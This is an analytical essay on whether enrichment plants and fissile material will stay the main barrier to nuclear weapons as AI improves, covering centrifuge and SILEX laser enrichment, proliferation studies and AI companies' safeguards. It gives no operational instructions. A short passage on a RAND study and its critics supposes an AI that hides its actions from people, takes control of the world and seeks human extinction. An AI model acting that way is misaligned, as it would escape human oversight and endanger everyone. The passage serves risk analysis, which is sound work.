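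The World Nuclear Association's figures for energy per SWU give the following comparison for the same kilogram of fuel:

| Method | Electricity per SWU | Electricity for 1 kg of fuel | Multiple of the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | About 25,000 kWh | About 200,000 kWh | About 900 million |
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400–2,500 kWh | 19,000–20,000 kWh | About 90 million |
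| Centrifuge | 40–50 kWh | 320–400 kWh | 1.5–1.8 million |

When a centrifuge plant, Georges Besse II, replaced the diffusion plant at Tricastin in France, the power used per SWU fell by a factor of between 28 and 35. The operator, Orano, says that the new plant draws 50 megawatts where the old one drew 2,500, which is fifty times less. The French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, gives 75 megawatts against 3,000, which is forty times less. The reduction per SWU is smaller because the old plant had a larger capacity, 10.8 million SWU a year against 7.5 million.

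A new enrichment method is not always an improvement. In the 1970s, engineers in Brazil and South Africa tried aerodynamic processes, which send the gas around a tight bend at high speed so that the heavier molecules drift outward. These processes needed more than 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and a South African plant of the early 1980s needed about 10,000. Neither process is in use today.

Even centrifuges took decades to replace gaseous diffusion. Russia stopped using diffusion in 1992, France in 2012 and the United States in 2013, about half a century after centrifuges became practical. Owners could keep running diffusion plants they had already paid for as long as electricity was cheap enough, and at Paducah electricity made up 70 percent of the production cost.

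### Floor space and time

There is no general formula for the smallest possible enrichment plant, as there is for the minimum energy. A year's fuel for a large reactor requires about 180 tonnes of natural uranium, which would fit into ten cubic metres as solid metal. Almost all of a plant's floor space goes to machinery, pipes and access for maintenance. There must be some physical minimum size, because molecules take time to move and a thin gas needs volume, but it depends on the enrichment method.

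Centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller as well as reducing their energy use. Orano says that the buildings of Georges Besse II are half as high as those of the old plant, and that the new plant doesn't need river water for cooling. Centrifuge plants can also be economic at smaller capacities, for example less than 2 million SWU a year according to the World Nuclear Association, and their owners can expand them later. A stronger rotor would let each machine do more, so a plant would need fewer machines and less floor space for the same output.

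The time uranium spends inside a plant also varies greatly with the technique. ASN reports that the diffusion plant at Tricastin held 3,000 tonnes of material at any moment, while its replacement holds 6 tonnes. If both plants made the 5 percent fuel of the earlier example at full capacity, the old one would hold about two months' worth of feed and the new one a few hours' worth.

Construction time depends even less on physics. K-25 began production in February 1945, about 21 months after work started on its power station, even though its central component was unfinished for most of that time. The extension of Georges Besse II uses a proven technique but will take much longer. Orano launched it in October 2023 at a cost of more than €1.7 billion, according to the company's *Progress on Georges Besse 2 plant extension project*. Its *Laying of the foundation stone of the Georges Besse 2 plant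 extension* forecasts the first output in 2028 and completion in 2030. In the Netherlands, Urenco approved the second stage of an expansion at Almelo in 2025 and expects it to come online in 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). A plant extension now takes three times as long as a wartime plant of an untried kind because a government at war spent money and took risks that a company with customers and a safety regulator would not.

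So of everything a plant uses, only the uranium is close to a physical limit. *AI and Cheap Weapons* calls the physical requirements of enrichment irreducible. That is right for the uranium, but energy, floor space and time all depend on the technique. It is harder to say how much they could still fall. Centrifuges entered service in the 1960s, and no other method has since displaced them commercially. Physics allows a much better method, but the lack of a successor in sixty years suggests that one is hard to find or build.

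## The argument that materials and plants remain the obstacle

Enrichment is far from its physical limits on energy, floor space and time, but anyone who wants enriched uranium must still build a plant, buy from someone who has one, or steal. Many experts expect this to stay true for years, even as AI improves. Their argument has four steps:

1. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material.
2. Making fissile material takes equipment, uranium and time.
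3. Intelligence cannot replace equipment, uranium or time.
4. So AI helps less with nuclear weapons than with weapons whose main cost is expertise.

Nobody disputes the first step, because only fissile material can sustain the chain reaction. The other steps depend on technology and economics, and each is open to challenge. The conclusion is also only comparative, since AI might help a nuclear programme somewhat while helping other weapons programmes much more. Even a little help could matter with a weapon this destructive.

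### Where expertise is the main cost

*AI and Cheap Weapons* compares weapons by what makes them hard to get. Cyberattacks depend almost entirely on expertise. Biological weapons also require a laboratory, which the essay considers affordable even for groups without state backing. Chemical weapons are harder to classify because governments control some of the ingredients. Nuclear weapons have the clearest physical barrier.

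The essay contrasts this with Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed because its members did not understand the organisms they were growing. According to the essay, technical advice would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That is plausible but untestable, and the cult may also have lacked the practical skill that biology requires. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks from AI and found the results ambiguous. The difference between biological and nuclear weapons is real but may be smaller than the essay suggests.

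A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose that expertise makes up a share s of a project's cost and that AI makes it free. The project then becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If AI made expertise free, a project would become ten times cheaper if expertise were 90 percent of its cost, but only 1.25 times cheaper if expertise were 20 percent, however capable the AI is. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

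It is hard to decide what counts as expertise. Most of the price of enrichment pays for building and running the machines, which includes the wages of the people who design, make and maintain them, so part of what looks like a physical cost is the cost of skilled work.

Advice from an AI would barely change the price of the machines, but better designs or automated factories could lower it. *AI and Cheap Weapons* makes its claim about enrichment in a discussion of technical assistance, and the claim is sound for that kind of help. "Irreducible" is too strong, though, if AI can also redesign or build the plants.

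### Material that already exists

The argument also assumes that a weapons programme has to make its own fissile material, but a thief could take it from existing stocks.

Case Lackner and Kara (2025) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation that brought nuclear security experts and AI developers together in 2025. They argue that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a crude one might be possible with information that is already public. Such a group mainly lacks the material, so they treat the security of existing material and nuclear sites as the most urgent concern.

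This partly supports the bottleneck argument. If the necessary information is already public, an AI that explains it adds less danger than one might fear. But safety then depends on guards and fences as well as on the difficulty of enrichment.

The *Research Update* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced AI, reaches much the same view. The nuclear experts it consulted consistently said the most severe outcomes would be theft of material that might be usable in a weapon and sabotage of a nuclear site that releases a lot of radiation. The Forum says the nuclear field has more physical barriers and more mature security practices than biology and cybersecurity. Because a would-be bomb-maker mainly lacks material, the Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what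 AI models can do.

The two publications should count as roughly one piece of evidence, because both draw on the same workshops, which the Forum funded. The Forum's members would also benefit if nuclear site operators bore most of the responsibility. But the emphasis on material came from nuclear security specialists, who have no obvious reason to favour AI companies.

AI could make theft easier too. The experts worried most that a model could combine large amounts of scattered public information about a site and draw conclusions that few people would have the time or training to reach. They expected this to help mainly with planning a theft, since someone would still have to get into the building to carry it out. Some doubted that the newest models add much, because older software could already search large datasets.

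Nuclear sites have several independent layers of protection, so one weakness should not be enough for a thief to succeed. Operators and governments can also publish less about how they protect their sites. Theft is still an exception to the argument, because a thief might need only one badly guarded store.

Finished weapons are also an exception, at least for an AI that acted against people on its own initiative. A 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer says his team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

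They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. They considered engineered diseases and very powerful greenhouse gases more plausible threats. In every case, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

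The need to control physical systems fits the bottleneck argument, because even a hostile and very intelligent AI could do little without weapons or factories. But causing extinction is much harder than using one nuclear weapon, so the study offers little reassurance about ordinary proliferation. It also assumes the current number of warheads, but an AI that controlled a large automated industry might be able to build more.

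The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had taken control of the world could take as long as it needed to produce the material, because people would probably never regain control. In that scenario, however, people would have lost control before the AI built its first plant, so the difficulty of enrichment would not have prevented the takeover.

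### Whether equipment is still scarce for states

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who had advised the US State Department on proliferation, attacked the second step more directly in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He accepted that enrichment takes equipment but denied that a state would have much trouble getting it. He argued that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

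Kemp based this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on studies the American and British governments once kept secret. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research included interviews with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. When the United States designed its controls in the 1950s, the necessary engineering tools were among the most advanced in the world. Ordinary industry later caught up, and Kemp thinks the technological barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

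If Kemp is right, the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons is weak evidence that enrichment is hard. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. He thinks that most capable states held back because they valued their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, or because they faced no serious threat. International disapproval of nuclear weapons also played a part. He therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb and to rely less on restricting technology.

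Not all other specialists are convinced. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, praises the research. But in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he points out that American experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons, and he doubts that one article will settle the question.

Generalising from the countries that tried is also a problem, because a state that judged centrifuges too difficult may have left no programme to study. A history of twenty countries can therefore show that the technology was available to many states, but it is weaker evidence that it was available to nearly all. The secret government studies may partly fill this gap, since governments can estimate what a country could do even if it never tried.

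Kemp's argument also applies only to states, which have territory, industry, a budget and usually some years to spare. His evidence gives no reason to think a terrorist group could develop centrifuges and run a plant. Equipment remains a serious obstacle for small groups even if Kemp is right about states.

If most states could have developed centrifuges decades ago, as Kemp concludes, AI cannot be what first makes it possible for them. It could still make a programme faster, cheaper or easier to hide, which would leave other governments less time to persuade a state not to build weapons. The material bottleneck may also be less reassuring about states. According to Kemp, many of them have stayed non-nuclear by choice, and they could reverse that choice much faster than physical or industrial limits can change.

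### Whether AI can supply skill and organisation

The argument works only if its third step means that better thinking will not greatly reduce the equipment, uranium or time required. The step is easy to agree with because it can also be read as the weaker claim that nobody can enrich uranium just by thinking about it, which is obviously true. The stronger claim is false as a general rule. Centrifuges, for example, need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion did. But they took decades to replace it, so the history is consistent with the view that AI will make no great difference soon.

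Kemp's explanation of why some programmes failed suggests another objection. He told MIT News that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thinks the main limits in Libya, and possibly in Iraq, were the state's own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. If a government has money and can get equipment but can't organise people to use it, it lacks something closer to intelligence than to material. AI might be able to plan the work, find mistakes and do some of the jobs of experienced engineers.

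Bajema and Zarka (2025) reply in detail in *Revolution or Evolution?*. Their year-long study for the VCDNP, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, used interviews, a workshop and a survey to examine how AI could affect weapons programmes over the next five to ten years. The survey had about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and most of the main nuclear questions received 20 to 42 responses each.

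They sum up AI's effect on nuclear weapons development as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI could help with design, simulation, maintenance and the tuning of enrichment processes, but it cannot produce weapon-usable material or replace hands-on experience. In their judgement, it does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme. They call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser" because it most helps those who already have expertise and resources.

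Bajema and Zarka expect practical skill and organisational capacity to remain barriers even with advanced AI. They argue that AI depends on good data, and much of the data about nuclear weapons is secret. They also argue that people who need AI to answer basic technical questions are unlikely to be able to act on the answers. Existing methods work, and weapons programmes tend to choose a proven method over a new one. Even a rich state may find it hard to use AI well, because its AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely belong to the same organisation.

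The study carefully records experts' opinions, but there are few past cases of AI in weapons programmes to check them against, and most of the people surveyed came from the United States and its allies. One of their reasons, that governments prefer proven methods, could easily still hold after a big improvement in AI. But their warnings about unreliable answers and the need for specially prepared data reflect the models of 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then.

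More recent evidence that AI can fill gaps in expertise comes from biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes an exercise in which five biologists worked with specialists in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Two teams had experts in plant diseases, and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts. The best team of generalists beat one of the expert teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

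The system card also reports weaknesses that would matter in a large engineering project. In separate tests, the model made some errors of a factor of ten or more. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew the subject were more likely to catch these mistakes. Participants in all these exercises only produced plans and did not have to make them work in a laboratory or factory.

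The evidence from biology suggests that AI can already replace some specialist knowledge, but it is less informative about organisation. An AI could keep track of parts, budgets and deadlines for a government that had never run a big technical project. But officials who hide failures from their superiors would probably hide them from the AI too, and a leader would have to be willing to take its advice. Libya's programme might have gone better with such a system, but the problems Kemp describes were partly political, and better technical advice would not necessarily have solved them.

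Bajema and Zarka do not expect their conclusion to hold forever. They think AI could do more of the practical work if it is better integrated with robots, and that the need for human skill could fall faster if models match or exceed human knowledge in every field. They also report that AI combined with 3D printing and robotics could help a programme finish sooner and attract less notice. This combination would improve access as well as efficiency for a state with some industry but little nuclear experience, which is hard to reconcile with their summary.

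### How AI companies act on the argument

The leading AI companies have mostly accepted that materials are the bottleneck, and this affects what they test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself as "Tracked Categories". For these, OpenAI sets danger thresholds, measures its models against them, and prepares safeguards before a model reaches them. The framework lists nuclear and radiological threats under "Research Categories", which are possible dangers that OpenAI wants to understand better before it treats them in the same way.

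To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "New" means that people could not cause the same harm without advanced AI. Nuclear weapons are severe enough, so the doubt presumably concerns one of the other criteria.

OpenAI gives its reasons in a later document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which cites physical barriers, including access to fissile material and specialised equipment. It adds that much of the necessary information is classified, so nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The framework covers the risk of nuclear attacks, but its levels for rating a model's danger refer only to biological and chemical threats.

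The physical barriers are a reason to think the risk is low, but secrecy may prevent OpenAI from measuring it. A company that relied only on the physical barriers could miss a change in the risk because it would not be testing for one. OpenAI says it will keep working on how such threats might arise and consult national security officials about how to assess them.

Anthropic's safety policy used to give nuclear weapons more attention. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for AI that could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The weapons thresholds in the September system card cover only chemical and biological weapons, and no section of the card is about nuclear weapons. The higher threshold applies to a model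 that could replace the rare human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is therefore concentrating its tests on fields where expertise is the obstacle, as the bottleneck argument implies it should.

This makes sense for small groups, which cannot produce fissile material. It is less reassuring about states with moderate resources, which might be able to build a plant and could benefit from help running it. Anthropic also considers a broader danger, in which AI automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. In September 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not capable enough to do this, mainly because AI had not doubled the speed of the company's own AI progress and the model could not replace the company's senior researchers. Neither reason is based on a direct test of nuclear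 engineering, so a model could become quite useful to an enrichment programme without reaching that level of capability.

Anthropic has nevertheless tried to limit the nuclear knowledge that its models provide. In 2025 it announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish the two kinds of conversation.

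The agency had to protect secrets and the company had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. For those figures to hold, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been about nuclear weapons. Such conversations are rare in real use, so even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than genuine ones.

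The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a portion of real conversations. It flagged conversations that only discussed news from the Middle East. A second system, which looks at several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running.

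A developer can build such a classifier and still believe that material is the bottleneck. Knowledge still matters to a state that has a plant or a thief who has stolen material, and a filter costs little compared with guarding a nuclear site. The filter only covers models that run on a company's own computers. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a filter. For those users, the shortage of fissile material is still the main barrier.

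## The argument that plants can shrink

The case against relying on a material bottleneck is that enrichment plants have shrunk before and could shrink again. The change from diffusion to centrifuges sharply cut the energy that enrichment needs and made plants smaller, and physics allows further cuts. AI could speed up the search for the next method. If all this is right, the size of today's plants is a poor guide to their size in twenty years.

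This argument removes one reason for assuming that plants won't shrink, though it doesn't predict that they will. That is enough to worry anyone whose safety policy depends on the assumption. How much to worry depends on how hard the next method is to find and build. The jump from diffusion to centrifuges makes this look easier than it has usually been, since most new methods have failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, reviews the alternatives in its *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026). Of the many enrichment processes engineers have developed, the NRC counts only three as candidates for commercial use, and only diffusion and centrifuges have ever run on a large industrial scale.

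The third candidate, laser enrichment, has come closer to replacing the centrifuge than any other method since the 1960s, so its history is the best available test of the argument.

### Thirty years of SILEX

The two isotopes of uranium absorb very slightly different colours of light, so engineers can tune a laser to a colour that affects uranium-235 and leaves uranium-238 almost untouched. The plant then separates the material that responded to the light from the rest.

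In principle, laser enrichment avoids the main waste in older methods. The United States ran a laser programme for 27 years and spent more than $2 billion on it before the company in charge, USEC, gave up in 1999, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016). More than twenty countries, including South Korea and Iran, have tried laser enrichment, and Slakey and Cohen report that they had little success.

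The method that survived is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented it in Sydney in the 1990s, according to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, a page from Silex Systems, the company they worked for. The Australian and US governments classified the technology in June 2001. USEC, which had been a partner in the project, decided in 2003 that SILEX would also cost too much to commercialise.

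General Electric bought the rights in 2006 and set up Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which later became a joint venture with Hitachi. On 25 September 2012 the NRC licensed GLE to build and run a commercial plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, but GLE never built it. GLE gave up the licence in January 2021, as its ownership passed to Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium company Cameco, according to NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. The company kept a test facility running in Wilmington, where it scaled up its equipment from laboratory size to an industrial-size separator.

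In May 2025 GLE began a large demonstration there. World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration* (2025) reported that after five months the company said it had enough data to be confident of commercial use, and that it planned to make hundreds of kilograms of low-enriched uranium by the end of the year. An outside reviewer confirmed that the technology had reached level 6 on the US Department of Energy's nine-level technology readiness scale. Level 7 requires a demonstration with full-scale production equipment, which Silex Systems' *Global Laser Enrichment* lists as still to be done.

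The second licence came on 30 November 2026. It covers the construction and operation of a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, next to the old diffusion plant. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) describes the project as the first of its kind. The plant would cost $1.76 billion, according to *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah*, a report by the local public radio station WKMS. The licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, about a tenth of world capacity in 2022, and enrichment to no more than 8 percent uranium-235, well within the low-enriched range.

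GLE plans to start production by the end of 2030 and to reach full capacity in 2036. Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* reports that the company still has to make a final investment decision and do more work on scaling up the technology. The 2012 licence for a laser plant did not lead to one being built.

### What took so long

The basic physics was not the obstacle. People understood it well enough to start spending serious money on the American programme in the early 1970s, two decades before SILEX existed.

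Engineering explains much more of the delay. Mark Raizen, a physicist who works on ways of separating isotopes for medicine, attributes the end of the American programme mainly to the cost and complexity of its lasers. He said this in a debate with Francis Slakey that the American Physical Society reprinted in *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*. SILEX uses a different process, but it was also hard to develop. In 2013 Goldsworthy told Australian television that the technological hurdle was "just incredible" and had already taken twenty-odd years. SILEX reached the large demonstration twelve years later.

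The market accounts for most of the gap between the two licences. GLE said it abandoned the Wilmington plant because of poor market conditions, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 2*. This explanation is believable because the economics of the present project depend heavily on the price of uranium. However, a company has a motive to blame the market rather than its machines, and the technology was not ready either.

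In 2016 GLE agreed to buy about 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium hexafluoride, or tails, from the Department of Energy. It plans to use the Paducah plant first to enrich these tails back to the natural level of 0.7 percent uranium-235, so the plant's first product will compete with newly mined uranium. If the tails contain 0.25 percent uranium-235 and the plant strips them to 0.10 percent, as Russian plants do, then by the standard formulas each kilogram of natural-grade uranium would require 4.1 kilograms of tails and 1.8 SWU. At $92 per SWU, the market price in March 2022, the enrichment would cost about $164.

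In late 2016 uranium oxide sold for less than $20 a pound, or roughly $50 per kilogram of uranium. Turning tails into natural uranium would have lost money at that price even if enrichment had cost half as much. In early 2024 the price passed $100 a pound, or about $260 per kilogram, and the same process would have made a good profit with the same lasers.

Funding and political support followed the price. The United States uses about 13 million SWU a year and produces about 4.8 million, according to NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, and the government wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers. Kentucky and the local county have offered GLE incentives worth nearly $100 million, and Cameco has agreed to buy everything the plant makes. Regulation took up little of the three decades. The NRC (2026) finished its latest review in 16 months, two months early.

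### What AI would have changed

If today's AI had existed in 1995, it could not have contributed the basic idea, because people already had it, but it might have helped a great deal with the engineering. A long development programme involves thousands of choices about what to try next, and good models could have ruled out many dead ends before anyone built them. Some of the work would still have been slow, because GLE needed data from large equipment running for months.

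AI could not have changed the price of uranium in 2016, but it may be affecting it now. Silex Systems lists AI and data centres among the reasons for rising electricity demand, which is reviving interest in nuclear power. AI's clearest contribution to laser enrichment so far is probably its demand for electricity.

The commercial history may understate the danger, though, because a government that wanted weapons would not need to make a profit and could accept a process that no utility would pay for. This is a fair objection to using SILEX as a guide, and it means that the years lost to low prices should count for little in judging the weapons risk. The engineering difficulty still counts. The American programme had public money for most of its life, and a weak uranium market did not hold back all of the many national efforts that Slakey and Cohen mention.

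AI could also lead more people to try. Few governments will start a programme if failure costs $2 billion. If AI made the design work much cheaper, more teams could afford to risk failure, and the chance that at least one succeeds would rise even if each attempt remained unlikely to succeed. Success in Kentucky would encourage further attempts by proving that the effort can be worthwhile.

An AI that found a cheap way to separate medical isotopes would not necessarily have found a cheap way to enrich uranium. Raizen designed his own technique for elements with a relatively simple atomic structure. He thought it unlikely to compete with existing methods for uranium, whose atomic structure is very complex. He is judging his own invention, but other specialists can check his physical reasoning.

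### The dispute over laser enrichment and weapons

The public argument began in March 2010, when Slakey, a physicist at Georgetown University and the American Physical Society, and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, published an article in *Nature* calling for an end to laser enrichment. They pointed to sixty years of exponential improvement in efficiency and warned that enrichment was heading towards cheap technologies so small that satellites could hardly detect them.

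That trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the improvement came from the change from diffusion to centrifuges, and a single change is not enough to predict when the next will come. In a longer version of their argument, Slakey and Cohen considered it fair to assume that the best efficiency would double by 2020. No laser plant was operating by then, and centrifuges still dominated the market.

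Their economic argument has held up better. They calculated that if lasers halved the cost of enrichment and consumers received all the savings, the average American household would save 66 cents a month. Even with generous assumptions about the growth of nuclear power, they estimated that a household could realistically expect to save at most 45 cents. They concluded that the public was being asked to accept a new security risk for almost nothing, and that the NRC should assess the risk before granting a licence. The case for the Paducah plant now rests more on security of supply, which they did not weigh.

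Slakey and Cohen also responded to the argument that another country would develop the technology anyway. They argued that enrichment methods have historically spread to hostile states only after someone has proved them on an industrial scale, so even a delay is worthwhile. This fits Bajema and Zarka's finding that weapons programmes prefer proven methods. If this is right and the Kentucky plant works, the riskiest moment for laser enrichment would come in the 2030s.

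GE Hitachi first responded that proliferation was not the NRC's business. The American Physical Society then petitioned the regulator to require a proliferation assessment with every enrichment licence application. According to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, the Federation of American Scientists, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and some members of Congress supported the petition. The NRC rejected the petition in 2013.

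The developer, General Electric, commissioned an outside panel, which concluded that laser enrichment posed no greater proliferation risk than other methods. Panel member Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, said the critics had relied on 1980s marketing that may have exaggerated how small a laser plant could be. He said the panel had seen the real plans, and that the proposed plant would cover half a square kilometre. His comments appear in Laser Focus World's *Laser-based uranium enrichment plant sparks controversy* (2012).

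General Electric did not publish the report, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The claim that the critics used old marketing is also hard to accept in full. Slakey and Cohen's figure of 75 percent less space than a centrifuge plant came from a 2009 magazine article about the company, and Acton writes that GE Hitachi itself boasted of a smaller plant that would use less energy. A US government assessment that Slakey quoted in his debate with Raizen was less reassuring than the panel. According to the assessment, a laser plant might be easier to build without detection, and the project would probably renew other countries' interest in the technology.

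The developer's other defence was secrecy. In *Nuclear Enrichment Revolution Meets Weapon Fears*, a television report that Carnegie republished (Acton 2013), Goldsworthy says that tight security will stop the technology from spreading at all. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, replies that secrets are very hard to keep for long, especially from foreign governments. The obvious precedent is A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation research centre in Washington, thought the argument about theft partly missed the point, because the most sensitive fact, that the method could work, had already leaked.

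The best-known technical study is from 2016, when Ryan Snyder used publicly known physics to model a laser plant and compared it with a similar centrifuge plant. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016), he concluded that the laser plant might need less space, energy and technical skill. His results were preliminary, and he could not know whether SILEX works as he assumed, because the details are secret. The panel concluded that governments should carry out a formal public assessment using real design data.

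Two American organisations returned to the subject after the 2025 demonstration. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *SILEX* that laser enrichment is well beyond the abilities of terrorist groups. It worries instead about technologically capable states that could add lasers to an existing nuclear programme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also expects a secret laser programme to be difficult and require highly specialised expertise, but it thinks the technology would lower the barrier for a determined government.

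The two assessments agree, but they add little new evidence. NTI bases its estimate of a plant's size on a 2016 study that appears to be Snyder's, and CSIS notes that independent checks of GLE's claims are limited. Most of what outsiders believe about the size of laser plants therefore comes from one preliminary model and from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. CSIS says the debate often relies on outdated analyses of earlier laser experiments and asks for a modern public assessment, sixteen years after Slakey and Cohen asked for one. Acton said in 2013 that neither he nor anyone else knew whether the risks of laser enrichment outweighed the benefits, which is still a fair description.

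### Smaller per SWU, but not small

Kerr and the critics disagreed partly because they had different plants in mind. Kerr was describing a full-scale commercial plant, while the critics feared a secret plant doing far less work. A technique that needs less space per SWU can still fill an enormous site if the owner wants a lot of SWU.

The area of a plant is roughly

A = a × S,

where S is the number of SWU it performs each year and a is the area needed for each one. If lasers cut a to a quarter, a plant of 6 million SWU a year would need as much space as a centrifuge plant of 1.5 million. Nobody would call either of them small.

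The first commercial plant to use the technology that might make plants small would be a large industrial complex. The NRC's draft environmental statement, published in March 2026, describes a 130-hectare site with a capacity of 6 million SWU a year. It would have two electrical substations, cooling towers, its own wastewater treatment plant and five storage areas for uranium cylinders. GLE expects to employ up to 350 people at full capacity. Each year about 900 trucks would bring uranium in, 300 would take enriched uranium away and 800 would carry tails.

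Much of that site has little to do with lasers. The NRC notes that, apart from the separation step, the plant would receive and handle uranium much as any other enrichment plant does. The uranium would also take up as much space as before, so the area per SWU cannot fall as fast as the separating equipment shrinks. If that equipment took up half of a plant and a new method cut it to a quarter of its former size, the whole plant would shrink by a factor of only 1.6.

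The company's own claims are also narrower than the public debate suggests. According to the NRC, GLE expects lower costs than centrifuges, but its projection of a smaller physical footprint is relative to two earlier laser methods. Silex Systems does claim a smaller footprint than centrifuges, but it calls this an "environmental" footprint, which may not mean floor area. The NRC describes the technology as still under development, so all these claims are forecasts.

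GLE estimates that its laser plant would cost $1.76 billion for 6 million SWU a year, or about $290 per SWU of annual capacity. Orano is spending more than €1.7 billion to add about 2.5 million SWU of annual centrifuge capacity in France, or at least €680 per SWU. If GLE's estimate holds, laser capacity would cost less than half as much. But Orano is extending a plant that uses a proven technique, while GLE has never built a commercial plant, and first attempts tend to cost more than planned.

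None of this refutes the critics. A plant in Kentucky is large because its owners want to supply the equivalent of about 40 big reactors, so its size is little guide to the smallest plant that could be useful to a weapons programme. The right comparison for that question is between a small laser plant and a small centrifuge plant. Snyder attempted it, and his tentative answer favours the critics. But Slakey and Cohen themselves point out that centrifuge plants are already hard to find, so lasers would make an existing problem worse.

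### 3D printing

Lasers would change how a plant separates uranium, while 3D printing, which builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, could change how people make the plant. In *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015), an article in *The Washington Quarterly*, Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that the technology could let a state make for itself what export controls now stop it from buying, and that digital designs would be easier to share than physical goods. A printer might also replace some of an experienced machinist's skill, because much of the knowledge would be in the file and the machine.

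Sceptics accepted that printing was improving but doubted that it mattered much for nuclear weapons. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who had worked in the American weapons programme, argued in a 2017 paper for the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium that the concern was exaggerated. Printing does not provide fissile material, and conventional machine tools can already do most of what a programme needs. Someone with a design file still has to choose the right settings, test the result and work out why parts fail, which requires much of the tacit knowledge that printing was supposed to remove. Kemp's conclusion that nearly all states could already build a basic centrifuge supports this view, though printing might still help a state whose industry is weaker than those he studied.

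Printing also does less to shrink a plant than the debate suggests. A printed machine that works like a conventional one takes up the same space and uses the same electricity per SWU. Printing could shorten the list of things a programme has to buy abroad, which is one part of its footprint but not the part that laser enrichment threatens to reduce. It would affect the plant itself only if it let engineers build a better machine than conventional manufacturing allows, and the limit of the enrichment method would still cap the gain.

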